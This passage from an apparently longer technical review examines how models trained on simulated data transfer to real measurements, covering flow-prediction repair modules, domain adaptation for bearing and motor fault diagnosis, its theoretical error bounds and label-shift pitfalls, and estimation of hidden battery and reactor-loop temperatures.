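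1. Pretrain a network on simulated data, fine-tune it on measured data, and freeze it. Call its prediction h₀.
2. Train a second network, the repair module, on the same measured data. It receives the recent frames and the current prediction, and produces a correction.
3. Apply the repair module 12 times, adding a fifth of its correction each time, and keep all the predictions from h₀ to h₁₂.
4. Divide the predictions into groups of waves with similar length and direction, separately for each measured quantity.
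5. For each group, use other measured data to choose how much of each repair to include, then add the groups together.

The combination within each group is

h₀ + w₁(h₁ − h₀) + w₂(h₂ − h₀) + … + w₁₂(h₁₂ − h₀)

If every weight w is zero, the group keeps the original prediction. (The full method can also shrink h₀.) Successive repairs are nearly identical, which would make the weights unstable, so the method penalizes large weights. It uses separate groups because repeated repairs help some waves and harm others. In one test on the fixed cylinder, the best number of repairs was lower for the shortest waves than for the longest.

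Cho and Park tested six networks on all five systems in RealPDEBench. The method had a lower root-mean-square error than ordinary fine-tuning in all 30 combinations. With a single repair module, the total error was 14.5% lower than with the same repairs applied equally to all waves, even when Cho and Park chose the best number of repairs for each case.

The gains were uneven, however. For the three networks studied most closely, a version with three repair modules reduced total error by 26% compared with fine-tuning, but 88% of that reduction came from the fixed cylinder. Combined error on the other four systems fell by about 6%, and U-Net's error on the flame fell by less than 1%.

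Even the large gain on the fixed cylinder depends on the error measure. A small share of the test sequences accounts for most of the squared error, and the method mainly improved those. The relative error, which weights the sequences about equally, barely changed for U-Net and got slightly worse for another network. If the high-error sequences were the most extreme flows, this result would suggest that the method helps with coverage holes, but Cho and Park don't identify them.

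Despite the method's name, the prediction it retains comes from an already fine-tuned network, so whatever the network forgot during fine-tuning is missing from h₀. Cho and Park therefore also tried starting from networks trained only on simulated data. The table shows the errors for one of them, a Fourier neural operator, again multiplied by 100. Both repaired versions use three modules.

| System | Simulated only | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, then repaired | Simulated only, then repaired |
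|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cylinder | 7.39 | 5.45 | 3.43 | 2.46 |
| Motor-driven cylinder | 2.85 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Vibrating cylinder | 4.26 | 1.27 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Foil | 2.74 | 1.20 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| Combustion | 3.63 | 2.25 | 2.20 | 2.35 |

Skipping fine-tuning worked better for the fixed and vibrating cylinders and worse for the other three systems. So fine-tuning can discard something useful learned from simulation, but it can also make corrections that the repair modules cannot fully replace. For combustion, repairing the simulation-trained network was less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning, perhaps because the simulated flames were too different from the real ones.

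The method also cannot treat extreme conditions differently, because it chooses which waves to retain and which to repair, then uses the same weights under every operating condition. Without the penalty on large weights, the combination provably fits the data used to choose the weights at least as well as the original prediction does, but this guarantee does not extend to other data. A repair that works on ordinary flow could make the prediction worse in a coverage hole.

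### When the simulator is wrong

Preserving the simulator's predictions for conditions missing from the measured data is useful only if those predictions are accurate. If the pump simulator leaves out boiling, replaying its 110 °C runs during fine-tuning will preserve that error.

Replay can block a useful correction. In the two-weight model, fine-tuning raised the prediction at 110 °C from 4.5 to 5.2 mm/s. The cool measurements fit two explanations. Real vibration may rise faster with temperature than the simulator assumes, all the way up to 110 °C, in which case 5.2 is the better prediction and replay would pull the model back towards 4.5. Or the difference at 60 °C may come from something that matters only in cool liquid, in which case 4.5 is better.

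There is some evidence that models can make accurate predictions without training on measured examples. Mian and colleagues describe an earlier study in which researchers fine-tuned Walrus on a few simulations of a heavy fluid sinking into a lighter one. When they applied it to laboratory measurements, the predicted mixing grew at a rate within the range seen in experiments, although Walrus had trained on no measurements. In RealPDEBench, however, networks trained only on simulated data had higher average errors in all five systems, even under conditions that the researchers had simulated directly.

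It is also unclear whether the knowledge that replay preserves will carry over to sensor readings. Mian and colleagues measured forgetting by testing Walrus on simulated flow. Measured flow contains camera noise, so a large network may learn to distinguish it from simulated flow and process the two differently. In a real emergency, the pump monitor might respond to noisy readings from hot liquid as it learned to respond to noisy readings from cool liquid, even if it still handled simulated hot liquid perfectly.

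The fixed-cylinder data could be used to test whether retaining what a model learned from simulation improves its predictions for real flows outside the range used for fine-tuning. Researchers could fine-tune the model on measured flows with Reynolds numbers up to 8,000, with and without replaying simulations up to 12,000, and compare the two versions on measured flows between 8,000 and 12,000. A good result would still be weak evidence that replay helps with flames, because simulations of flames are much less accurate, even under conditions that researchers have measured.

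## Machine faults that are simulated but rarely measured

Fine-tuning needs labelled measurements, which may not exist for machine faults. A plant can have years of sensor readings but no record of which ones, if any, came from a damaged machine. Domain adaptation suits this situation because it combines labelled simulated data with unlabelled measurements.

Much of the research on machines concerns rolling bearings, which support turning shafts. Most rotating machines have them, they wear out, and engineers understand well how a damaged one vibrates.

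### How a damaged bearing vibrates

A rolling bearing has an inner ring around the shaft, an outer ring in the housing, and balls or rollers between the two. Suppose a small pit forms in one of the rings. Every time a roller passes over it, there is a small impact, and the bearing and its support vibrate briefly, like a struck bell. The time between impacts depends on the shaft's speed, the shape of the bearing and which part is damaged. If the rollers don't slip and press straight outwards, the rates are:

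impacts per second, outer ring = (n/2) × f × (1 − d/D)

impacts per second, inner ring = (n/2) × f × (1 + d/D)

Here n is the number of rollers, f is the number of shaft turns per second, d is the diameter of a roller and D is the diameter of the circle through the rollers' centres. If 12 rollers with a diameter of 7.5 mm sit on a circle with a diameter of about 33.5 mm, and the shaft turns 1,000 times a minute, a pit causes about 78 impacts a second in the outer ring or about 122 in the inner ring.

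Braig, Mauthe and Zeiler (2025), in *A Study on the Use of Simulation Data for Data-Driven Fault Diagnosis*, simulated bearings of this kind. They treated the bearing and its support as one mass on a damped spring, so that each impact produces a vibration that fades:

x(t) = A e^(−ζω_n t) sin(ω_d t)

A is the initial size of the vibration, ζ controls how quickly it fades, ω_n is the natural frequency, and ω_d is the slightly lower frequency at which the damped system vibrates. The simulator, which runs in seconds, produces one such vibration per impact, varies the timing to imitate slipping rollers and an unsteady motor, and adds noise.

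The researchers chose the mass, stiffness and damping by fitting this curve to vibration they had measured on a bearing with a damaged outer ring. The simulator could then generate inner-ring and roller faults as well, but it needed one measured fault first, so a plant whose bearings had never failed would have no fault data to fit the curve to.

Measured faults take far longer to obtain than simulated ones. Many machines degrade slowly, so even an operator willing to run one to failure may wait years, as Moradi and Groth (2020) note in *On the application of transfer learning in prognostics and health management*. Each failure also covers only one combination of machine, fault, speed and load. Braig and colleagues measured 60 of the 64 possible combinations of four bearing set-ups, four states of health, two speeds and two loads.

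### Six hundred recordings from two test rigs

The two rigs differed only in how they supported the bearing. The researchers made ten one-second recordings for each of the 60 combinations, 600 in all, and simulated ten for each of the 64. The task was to classify each bearing as healthy or damaged at the inner ring, outer ring or rollers, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

The table gives the average accuracy on measured recordings that the researchers had kept for testing.

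| Training data | Multilayer perceptron | Convolutional network | Temporal convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated only | 49.2% | 59.7% | 55.4% |
| Measured only | 91.4% | 92.0% | 86.4% |
| Simulated, then fine-tuned on measured | 92.3% | 92.8% | 88.4% |

Pretraining on simulated data helped all three networks, but by only one or two percentage points. The results varied much more than that across bearing types and repeated runs. A large gain was very unlikely because the measured training data already contained every fault at every speed and load in the test.

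The researchers then kept only two recordings per combination, so some operating conditions could be missing from the measured training data. Pretraining raised accuracy from 68.4% to 71.8% for the multilayer perceptron and from 72.9% to 80.6% for the convolutional network, but the temporal convolutional network barely improved. This setup comes closer to testing operating conditions that have no measured data, but the gaps arose by chance among ordinary laboratory conditions, so it did not test performance on withheld extremes.

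Networks trained only on simulated data were roughly twice as accurate as guessing, which is far too low for a working monitor. This may be partly because of the inputs, which were the speed, the load and four statistics about the size and spikiness of the vibration. The researchers left out frequencies to avoid building physical knowledge into the inputs. The size of a vibration depends on everything around the bearing, which the simulator reduces to one mass and one spring. The simulator gets the geometry nearly right, and geometry mostly determines the timing of the impacts, but the inputs contained little information about that timing.

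Fine-tuning also caused forgetting. The convolutional network's accuracy on simulated test recordings fell from 97.3% after pretraining to 55.3% after fine-tuning. A network trained only on measured data scored 43.3%, so the fine-tuned network retained some of what it had learned from simulation.

### Making simulated and measured data look alike

Machine-learning researchers call each body of data a domain. In domain adaptation, a network called the feature extractor turns each reading into a list of numbers, its features, and a classifier diagnoses faults from them. Training adjusts the feature extractor until simulated and measured readings produce similar features. Researchers hope that a classifier trained on simulated features will also work on measured ones. They use the same idea for night-time images and for batteries at temperatures where they have no labeled data.

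One approach adds a distance between the two sets of features to the training loss:

loss = diagnosis error on simulated data + β × distance between the feature distributions

The weight β sets how much alignment matters. A common choice of distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It uses a similarity score that is close to 1 for two nearly identical lists of features and close to 0 for two very different ones:

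MMD² = average similarity within the simulated set + average similarity within the measured set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If both sets follow the same distribution, a simulated example resembles the measured examples as much as it resembles other simulated ones, and the result is about zero.

The other approach is adversarial training, which replaces the formula with a third network, the domain classifier:

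1. The feature extractor processes a batch of simulated and measured readings.
2. The fault classifier diagnoses the simulated ones, and training adjusts it and the feature extractor to reduce its errors.
3. The domain classifier guesses whether each list of features came from simulation or measurement, and training adjusts it to guess better.
4. Training adjusts the feature extractor in the opposite direction, so that the domain classifier guesses worse.

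The fourth step uses a gradient reversal layer, which Moradi and Groth describe as passing the features unchanged to the domain classifier, then multiplying the gradient that comes back by a negative number. If training succeeds, even a good domain classifier does no better than chance.

Both approaches compare the simulated set with the measured set as a whole, without requiring simulated inner-ring faults to line up with measured ones. Moradi and Groth warn that adversarial training ignores the boundaries between classes, so features near a boundary can become ambiguous.

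Braig and colleagues tried adversarial training on their bearing data without the measured labels. The three networks reached accuracies of 49.4%, 56.7% and 52.5%, compared with 49.2%, 59.7% and 55.4% when trained on simulated data with no adaptation. The unlabelled measurements brought no clear benefit, and two of the networks did slightly worse. Engineers call it negative transfer when a model performs worse with transfer than without it.

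### An error bound with a term nobody can check

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a model trained in one domain can do in another. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, with simulation as the source and measurement as the target, it is

measured error ≤ simulated error + ½d + λ

Simulated error is the share of simulated readings that the model misdiagnoses. Engineers can measure it directly.

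The domain distance, d, compares the two sets of readings. Take any two classifiers of the type in use and find how often they disagree on simulated readings and how often on measured ones. The distance is twice the largest difference between those two rates that any pair of classifiers can produce, so ½d lies between 0 and 1. Engineers can estimate it without labels, because seeing that two classifiers disagree doesn't require knowing which is right. The domain classifier in adversarial training provides a closely related estimate:

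distance ≈ 2 × (1 − its error rate on simulated data − its error rate on measured data)

If it separates the two sets perfectly, the distance is 2. If it is wrong half the time on each, the distance is 0.

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates on simulated and measured data that any single classifier of that type could achieve. It is small if one such classifier works well on both.

The proof is short. Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ:

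1. The model and h* can disagree on a simulated reading only if at least one of them is wrong. Their disagreement on simulated data is therefore at most the model's simulated error plus that of h*.
2. By the definition of d, their disagreement on measured data is at most ½d higher.
3. The model can be wrong about a measured reading only if it disagrees with h* or h* is wrong too. Adding the measured error of h* gives the bound.

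With limited data there is also a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the number of readings grows.

Suppose the simulated error is 3% and ½d is 5%. If λ is 2%, the measured error is at most 10%. If λ is 60%, the bound is 68%, which is useless. Domain adaptation reduces the simulated error and ½d, and engineers usually assume that λ is small. To check this, they need to test candidate classifiers on measured readings with correct diagnoses, including readings from faulty machines. A plant that has labels only for healthy readings can count false alarms but not missed faults.

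Alignment can also make λ larger. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a single number as input. Simulated values lie between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 are faults. Measured values lie between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 are faults. The rule "a fault is anything between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies every value correctly in both domains, so λ is 0 before alignment.

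Adding 1 to every simulated value and subtracting 1 from every measured one aligns the two sets. Both are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the distance between them is zero by any measure. But the simulated faults are now in the upper half and the measured faults in the lower half, so any classifier will be wrong about each value in exactly one of the domains. λ has risen from 0 to 1, and a model with no errors on simulated data misdiagnoses every measured reading.

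### False alarms from unequal fault rates

That example is contrived, but alignment can also fail in a more ordinary way. Engineers can simulate as many faults as they like, and often simulate as many faulty runs as healthy ones, but faults are rare in the measured log.

Suppose half the simulated pump runs contain a fault but only 2% of the measured readings do. If alignment is perfect, both sets have the same distribution of features. The model diagnoses faults from the features alone, so it reports a fault in the same share, q, of each set.

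A model's errors consist of false alarms and missed faults. As shares of all readings,

share reported as faulty = true share of faults + false alarms − missed faults

The reported share can therefore differ from the true share by no more than the total error rate. This gives

simulated error ≥ |q − 0.50|

measured error ≥ |q − 0.02|

and so

simulated error + measured error ≥ |q − 0.50| + |q − 0.02| ≥ 0.48

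The last step holds because the distances from q to two points on a line can't add up to less than the distance between the points.

If the model diagnoses every simulated run correctly, q is 0.50. It will then flag 500 of every 1,000 measured readings, although only 20 are faulty, so at least 480 are false alarms. If q is instead 0.02, the model might diagnose every measured reading correctly, but it would miss at least 96% of the simulated faults. Only the simulated data are labelled, and training penalises errors on them, so it favours the first outcome.

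In the bound, the two terms that engineers can measure, the simulated error and d, are both zero, but λ is at least 0.48. Weaker alignment permits a lower error on the measured data. If the model reports faults in 50% of the simulated runs and 10% of the measured readings, the minimum error falls to 0.08.

Zhao and colleagues proved a general lower bound of this kind for two classes. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) extended it to any number of classes. The bound applies even with unlimited readings from both domains.

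The effect also occurs in practice. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) describes tests by Zhao and colleagues on images of digits. Accuracy in the target domain rose quickly, then fell as training continued, even though accuracy in the source domain kept improving. The fall was larger when the shares of the digits differed more between the two domains. An engineer without measured labels would see only the improvement in source accuracy and wouldn't know when to stop training.

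Unequal fault rates don't explain the bearing result, because Braig and colleagues had nearly the same mix of faults in both sets and aligned recordings only with others from the same operating conditions. They suspect that alignment without labels blurred the differences between faults. Adaptation lowered accuracy even on simulated recordings in two of the three networks, which supports this explanation.

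### Aligning like with like

The proportion of faults can differ between simulated and measured data if the features of simulated faults match those of measured faults, and the features of healthy readings match too. Tachet des Combes and colleagues show that if features match perfectly within every class, the error rates on simulated and measured data add up to at most twice the highest error rate for any simulated class. If that highest rate is 3%, the sum is at most 6%.

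Matching within classes seems to need labels for the measured data, which are missing. One workaround is to use the model's own diagnoses of that data as pseudo-labels. If the model mistakes a measured fault for a healthy reading, alignment pulls that fault towards the simulated healthy readings and reinforces the mistake. Moradi and Groth caution that wrong pseudo-labels can considerably worsen a model. Braig and colleagues recommend trying pseudo-labels on bearings because their simulation-trained networks did better than guessing. However, those networks were 49% to 60% accurate, so at least two in five of the labels would be wrong.

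Reweighting needs less information. It gives each simulated class a weight equal to its share of the measured data divided by its share of the simulated data. For the pump, the weights are 0.02/0.50 = 0.04 for faulty runs and 0.98/0.50 = 1.96 for healthy ones. The weighted simulated set then contains 2% faults, so aligning it with the measured set no longer forces false alarms.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues estimate the measured share without labels. Suppose a model catches 90% of simulated faults, gives false alarms on 5% of healthy simulated runs, and flags 6.7% of the measured readings. If p is the share of measured faults, then

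0.90p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.067

and p is 0.02. The researchers added such weights to three existing adaptation methods. The new versions did better than the originals, and the improvement was greatest where the class shares differed most.

The calculation assumes that the model detects faults and raises false alarms at the same rates on measured data as on simulated data. If sensor noise raised the false-alarm rate on healthy pumps from 5% to 6.7%, the model would flag the same number of readings even with no faults present. If the measured log contains only healthy readings, the correct weight for faults is zero. Alignment can then correct the simulated healthy data but not the simulated faults, because there are no measured faults to align them with.

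A few labelled faults remove much of this uncertainty. Ben-David and colleagues show that when a model is trained on a mixture of measured and simulated data, with weight w on the measured part, its weighted error differs from its true error on measured data by at most (1 − w)(½d + λ). A larger w reduces the effect of the unknown λ but makes the result depend more on a handful of readings.

### Correcting simulated features with reinforcement learning

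*Digital Twin-Driven Adaptive Sim-to-Real Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that aims to correct the gap between simulation and measurement separately for each type of bearing fault. The gap differs between faults because a pit in the inner ring and a damaged ball, for example, produce different vibrations. A single correction for all faults may reduce the gap for one fault but increase it for another.

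The method leaves the simulator itself unchanged and corrects the features that a pretrained network computes from its output. The correction comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones earn the most reward:

1. The program receives the average and spread of the simulated features and of the measured ones.
2. It chooses four numbers, which shift and stretch the simulated features.
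3. Its reward is higher when the MMD between simulated and measured features is smaller and when the simulated fault classes stay further apart.
4. It repeats this for 500 episodes of 200 steps each.

During fine-tuning, the researchers add the corrected simulated examples only to the fault classes. This keeps the simulator's errors out of the healthy class, which has plenty of measured data.

The main test used XJTU-SY, a public set of recordings from bearings run until they failed. Measured examples made up 45% of the training data for each fault. Accuracy was 79.1% without pretraining and 80.3% with it. Adding conventional alignment by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) raised accuracy to 82.0%, and replacing that alignment with reinforcement learning raised it to 88.1%. Further changes to the training brought it to 90.5%.

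The six-point gain from reinforcement learning is large, but it's unclear why the method works. The researchers describe the corrections as specific to each fault, yet each of the four numbers applies to all 512 features, and the published formula doesn't show how they are divided among the faults. The researchers also report using one random seed. Neighbouring examples share three quarters of their readings, so the scores would be too high if the examples were split at random between training and testing.

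The results with fewer measured faults are more relevant to coverage holes. Overall accuracy fell from 90.7% when measured examples made up 70% of the fault data to 81.7% when they made up 10%. At 10%, the model recognised 92.3% of healthy bearings but only 72.8% of inner-ring faults and 69.0% of ball faults. About a third of the test examples it called healthy were faulty. Scarce measured faults therefore led to missed faults, which are usually more dangerous than false alarms.

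The researchers also froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its features for two other sets of bearings.

| Network that computes the features | CWRU benchmark | Slewing bearing |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 89.1% | 74.4% |
| Pretrained on simulation | 86.1% | 78.0% |
| Pretrained and aligned | 85.5% | 77.8% |
| Full method | 92.8% | 79.7% |

On CWRU, a widely used benchmark from Case Western Reserve University, pretraining on simulated data produced worse features than random weights. Only fine-tuning on measured data corrected this negative transfer; alignment did not. Pretraining did help on the slewing bearing, a large, slow type used in cranes and excavators, even though it differs more from the bearings in the main test. Similarity between machines was therefore a poor predictor of whether simulated data would help.

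### Motor faults from one to ten examples

Xia, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Directional Digital Twin Prototype Anchoring With Multi-Periodicity Learning for Few-Shot Fault Diagnosis*, assume that engineers can label a few measurements of each fault before the machine shuts down. They diagnose faults in an electric motor from the current in its windings. Current is easier to simulate accurately than vibration because the machinery around the motor disturbs it less.

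The simulator divides a cross-section of the motor into small triangles and solves the equations for the magnetic field in each. It represents a broken rotor bar as a bar that almost cannot conduct, a short circuit as a 5% drop in the resistance of one winding, and a misaligned rotor as a sideways shift of a hundredth of an inch. After rescaling, the simulated currents closely matched the measured ones, with correlations typically between 0.97 and 0.99.

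The method represents each state of the motor by a prototype, the average of the features of its examples, and assigns a new reading to the state with the nearest prototype:

1. Train the network on many small practice tasks made from simulated data, each with only a few labelled examples.
2. Collect between one and ten labelled measurements of each state of the real motor, and create extra examples by varying their features slightly.
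3. Adjust the network so that measured examples move towards the simulated prototypes of the same state, and simulated examples towards the measured prototypes.
4. Recalculate the measured prototypes and use them for diagnosis.

The third step aligns the data class by class, using real labels. The simulated prototypes are stable but biased, while the measured ones are unbiased but noisy, so each set limits the other's errors.

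With one labelled example per state, accuracy was 75%, 79% and 82% at the three motor speeds tested, compared with 25% for guessing. With ten examples per state, it was 87% to 88%. At 2,400 rpm, however, accuracy fell from 92% with five examples to 88% with ten.

The table shows average accuracy across all tests after the researchers removed parts of the method. The periodicity module cuts the current into whole cycles and lays them side by side so the network can compare one cycle with the next.

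| Version | 1,200 turns a minute | 2,400 | 2,700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80.6% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
| Without alignment | 80.1% | 86.2% | 85.9% |
| Without the periodicity module | 74.9% | 57.3% | 83.1% |
| Without either | 73.1% | 37.5% | 83.6% |

Alignment added about one percentage point or less at two of the speeds and 1.4 points at the third. The periodicity module added much more, so most of the improvement came from features that suit an alternating current. Without the module, however, alignment raised accuracy at 2,400 turns a minute from 37.5% to 57.3%. Alignment seems to matter most when the features transfer badly to begin with.

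Larger reductions in the distance between the domains also did not bring larger gains in accuracy. In the tests with five examples, alignment reduced the distance between simulated and measured class centres by 10%, 28% and 39% at the three speeds, from slowest to fastest, while accuracy rose by 2.8, 2.6 and 1.8 points.

Xia and colleagues state that their method is only for known faults on a motor that has a simulator. Their labelled and test examples also came from the same speed and load. The method could help once a new fault has occurred and a few readings of it exist, but it can't prepare a monitor for a fault that no one has measured.

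### Laboratory damage and machines in service

Both 2026 papers call their simulators digital twins. Ma, Flanigan and Bergés (2025), in *Digital Twin Technologies in Predictive Maintenance*, define a digital twin as a virtual model of a physical system that engineers regularly update with data from that system. Such updates could keep a simulator accurate as a machine ages. But the two papers describe simulators that generate a fixed set of training data, so the name alone is not evidence of a smaller gap between simulated and measured data.

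Ma and colleagues' approach estimates the simulation-to-measurement gap at each sensor and adjusts the simulated data to match. They demonstrated it on a model of a footbridge in Pittsburgh, where it reduced the error. However, the "measured" data were also simulated, with artificial noise added, so the test could not include any physics that the simulator lacked.

The bearing and motor studies used real sensors, but on laboratory rigs or purpose-built test equipment. Braig and colleagues mounted bearings that already had defects, and their description of introducing faults suggests that they damaged the bearings deliberately. Xia and colleagues used a laboratory drivetrain. The faults in the slewing bearing were machined under control at three levels of severity, although the test equipment stood at an industrial site. The faults in CWRU are also artificial.

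XJTU-SY comes closest to natural damage, because its bearings wore out while running. Its recordings include the faint early signs of a fault, which are missing when someone cuts a finished defect into a new bearing. But the bearings failed on a test rig, under controlled loads and speeds.

None of these studies tested simulated faults against failures in machines in ordinary use. Moradi and Groth mention an earlier study that transferred fault diagnosis from laboratory bearings to locomotive bearings in operation. Its training data were measured rather than simulated, so it is evidence only about transfer from the laboratory to the field.

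Even studies of the step from laboratory to field often simulate field conditions. Iunusova and Archenti (2025), in *Lab-to-Field Generalization Gap*, trained a model to detect an unbalanced rotor from bearing vibration, then tested it on laboratory recordings to which they had added electrical hum, random noise and sudden spikes. Domain adaptation raised accuracy by up to 30% under heavy noise. It gave fewer false alarms than an ordinary model but missed more cases of mild unbalance, especially when data were limited. Four of the five test recordings contained an unbalanced rotor, much like the four in the training set, so the test could not reveal the false alarms that unequal fault rates would cause in a workshop where most rotors are balanced.

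## Temperatures inside batteries and a reactor test loop

The temperature at the centre of a battery leaves no record to inspect, whereas engineers can sometimes label a mechanical fault afterwards by opening the failed machine to see which part broke. Under heavy load, the core of a lithium-ion cell can be 10 °C or more hotter than its surface, where the temperature sensors are. Laboratories can build a sensor into a test cell, but technical difficulties and cost limit this in vehicles. A simulator can supply the missing core temperatures as labels, as with the pump's motor windings.

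### Training without core temperatures

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Merging Physics-Based Synthetic Data and Machine Learning for Thermal Monitoring*, developed a method for cylindrical cells that needs no measured core temperatures for training:

1. Simulate the cell. One part of the simulator treats it as an electrical circuit, and another calculates how heat spreads through it and escapes. Repeat this with different loads and different values of the parameters, such as the strength of the cooling.
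2. Pretrain an LSTM, the kind of network used for lakes, to estimate the core temperature from signals that a battery's electronics can record, such as current, voltage and surface temperature.
3. Collect the same signals from the real battery.
4. Feed the battery's actual current and coolant temperature into the thermal part of the simulator, and keep the more reliable of the resulting core temperatures as pseudo-labels.
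5. Freeze the LSTM layer and retrain the layer above it on the pseudo-labels, while penalising differences between the features of simulated and measured data.

The pseudo-labels come from the simulator, so they repeat its mistakes. Any correction has to come from the measured signals.

The researchers tested the method on three cells with temperature sensors inside. Two of the cells followed city and highway driving patterns at −15, 5 and 25 °C, with currents of up to 10 A. The third, from a public Oxford dataset, carried currents of up to 30 A at 8 °C, and strong air cooling made its core about 7 °C hotter than its surface.

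With thermal parameters close to the true ones, the root-mean-square error was below 0.1 °C. When the researchers estimated heat capacity and thermal conductivity from general knowledge of similar materials, the errors on the Oxford cell's two driving patterns were 0.50 and 0.61 °C. The error below 0.1 °C probably comes from the gentler tests, because the paper says approximate parameters reduced accuracy only slightly on the Oxford cell. All these errors are small compared with a 7 °C difference between core and surface.

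The tests were somewhat easier than real use because the researchers had simulated the conditions they would test on, as with Lake Mendota. Here, those were the Oxford cell's driving patterns scaled up to 35 A. The researchers also adapted the network to unlabelled readings from the test patterns.

### An error that surface sensors cannot reveal

Zheng and colleagues changed the simulator's thermal parameters by up to 45% and its electrical resistances by up to 50%, then repeated the training to find out which parameters matter most.

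| Parameter with the wrong value | Error before adaptation | Effect of adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of cooling | Grows, but much less than the simulator's own error | Lowers the error, by over 35% in the worst mismatches |
| Heat capacity | Hardly changes | Sometimes raises the error slightly |
| Thermal conductivity | Grows | Helps little |
| Electrical resistance | Hardly changes | Little left to correct |

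A simpler model, with one temperature for the core and one for the surface, shows why conductivity is the difficult case. Once the temperatures have settled,

surface temperature = air temperature + Q × R_out

core temperature = surface temperature + Q × R_in

Q is the heat the cell produces. R_out is the resistance to heat flowing from the surface to the air, and R_in is the resistance to heat flowing from the core to the surface. Suppose the air is at 25 °C, Q is 2 W, R_out is 5 °C per watt and R_in is 2 °C per watt. The surface settles at 35 °C and the core at 39 °C. If the real cell conducts heat less well and R_in is 3 °C per watt, its core reaches 41 °C but its surface stays at 35 °C.

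A network that receives only current, voltage and surface temperature can't distinguish these two cells. The same inputs have different correct answers in simulation and reality, so aligning the inputs cannot help. Weaker cooling is easier to handle because it raises R_out and warms the surface, which the sensor records. Temperatures in a real cell keep changing, so conductivity can affect the surface temperature, but Zheng and colleagues found this effect very small.

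The error of under 0.1 °C therefore depends on accurate measurements of the cell's thermal properties. Without them, the error could be larger, and nothing recorded in service would show it. *Improving Fast Charging Safety With Core Temperature Estimation Via Kolmogorov-Arnold Network* (2026) also takes its training labels from a simplified thermal model, using parameters for one type of cell. Any error in those parameters carries over to an estimator trained this way.

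A laboratory can reduce the problem by measuring the conductivity of sample cells. A few real labels also help. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the pseudo-labels with core temperatures measured in the first quarter of each driving pattern, the errors were 44% and 62% lower than with accurate parameters and no real labels. They also suggest giving the network an input that responds to core temperature, such as the cell's internal resistance.

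### Closer to thermal runaway

None of these driving tests came near thermal runaway, in which chemical reactions heat a cell and the heat speeds up the reactions. An early step, the breakdown of a protective film on the negative electrode, starts at 90–120 °C, according to measurements cited in *Experimental Study of Thermal Runaway Process of 18650 Lithium-Ion Battery*. Zheng and colleagues used ordinary driving loads in surroundings no warmer than 25 °C. Their simulator does not include the reactions that drive runaway, so the core temperatures it calculates near runaway would not account for a major source of heat.

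Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thermal Runaway Temperature Prediction of Lithium‐Ion Battery Under Extreme High‐Temperature Shock*, held a flame to two types of battery until the batteries caught fire, and measured their temperatures. They then built a three-dimensional simulator that includes the runaway reactions. For the nickel-based battery, the simulated temperatures differed from the measured ones by an average of 7% over the first 52 seconds, with a root-mean-square error of 54 °C. For the iron-phosphate battery, the figures were 6.5% and 40 °C over the first 18 seconds.

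The simulator predicted the ignition time and the highest surface temperature well. It was less accurate between heating and ignition, when runaway had begun in only part of the battery and a warning would be most useful.

Li and colleagues used the simulator to produce data for other charge levels and distances from the flame, then trained neural networks on the measured and simulated data together. The best method had an average error below 5% in every condition studied. However, errors measured against simulated temperatures don't include the simulator's own error. A network within 5% of a simulator that is 7% off could be about 12% off the real battery if both errors are in the same direction.

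These tests also did not measure the core temperature, because the sensors were on the surface. The front of the nickel-based battery fell away during the fire, which ended the measurements there. The iron-phosphate battery probably never went into complete runaway.

Destroying batteries can provide measured data on thermal runaway. For *Multi-Scale Spatiotemporal Attention Network for Early Warning of Lithium-Ion Battery Thermal Runaway*, researchers triggered runaway in a large battery pack by heating it, overcharging it and driving a nail into it. Such recordings could be used to test a core-temperature estimator on extreme conditions withheld from its training, if some of the cells had internal sensors that survived long enough.

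### A reactor loop with five hidden temperatures

Nuclear engineers face a similar problem because coolant passes through places where no sensor fits. In *Graph Neural ODE Digital Twins for Control-Oriented Reactor Thermal-Hydraulic Forecasting*, Almukhametov, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained a network to forecast temperatures in a test loop that imitates a small reactor's cooling system. Electric heaters of up to 16 kW replace the nuclear fuel, and three separate water circuits carry the heat away through two heat exchangers.

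The researchers divided the loop into 17 volumes. Sensors measure the temperature in 12 of them, but the mixing chamber and both sides of each heat exchanger have no sensors. The model is a graph neural network, in which each volume is a node connected to the volumes with which it exchanges water or heat. It makes a forecast as follows:

1. Estimate the five missing starting temperatures with a linear formula based on neighbouring sensors, heater power and flow rates.
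2. Pass information between connected nodes, taking account of how fast the water is flowing.
3. Use a second network, called a neural ordinary differential equation, to calculate how quickly the state of each node is changing, and move forward by a short time step.
4. Convert the result into a temperature change, add it to the current temperature, and repeat.

For pretraining, the researchers used the System Analysis Module (SAM), a reactor simulation code that treats flow as one-dimensional. They varied heater power, flow rates and starting temperatures, and went beyond the limits of the experiments. This produced 700 simulated recordings of 300 seconds each. The training loss was

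loss = average of ((predicted rate − true rate) / σ)² over the volumes with a known temperature

Here "rate" is the rate of temperature change, and σ is its typical variation in that volume. The simulation provides all 17 temperatures, but the measured data used for fine-tuning include only 12, so the loss omits the five hidden temperatures. Fine-tuning can still change the estimates of these five because all the nodes share the same weights, but there are no measurements to check whether the estimates improve.

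The table gives the average error on simulated recordings that the researchers had kept out of training.

| Length of forecast | Volumes with sensors | Volumes without sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.17 °C | 0.54 °C |
| 60 seconds | 1.20 °C | 0.91 °C |
| 300 seconds | 3.66 °C | 2.18 °C |

Over longer forecasts, the hidden volumes had the smaller errors. This is probably because four of the five are in heat exchangers, while errors build up mainly as water travels along the pipes.

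### Different learning rates for different layers

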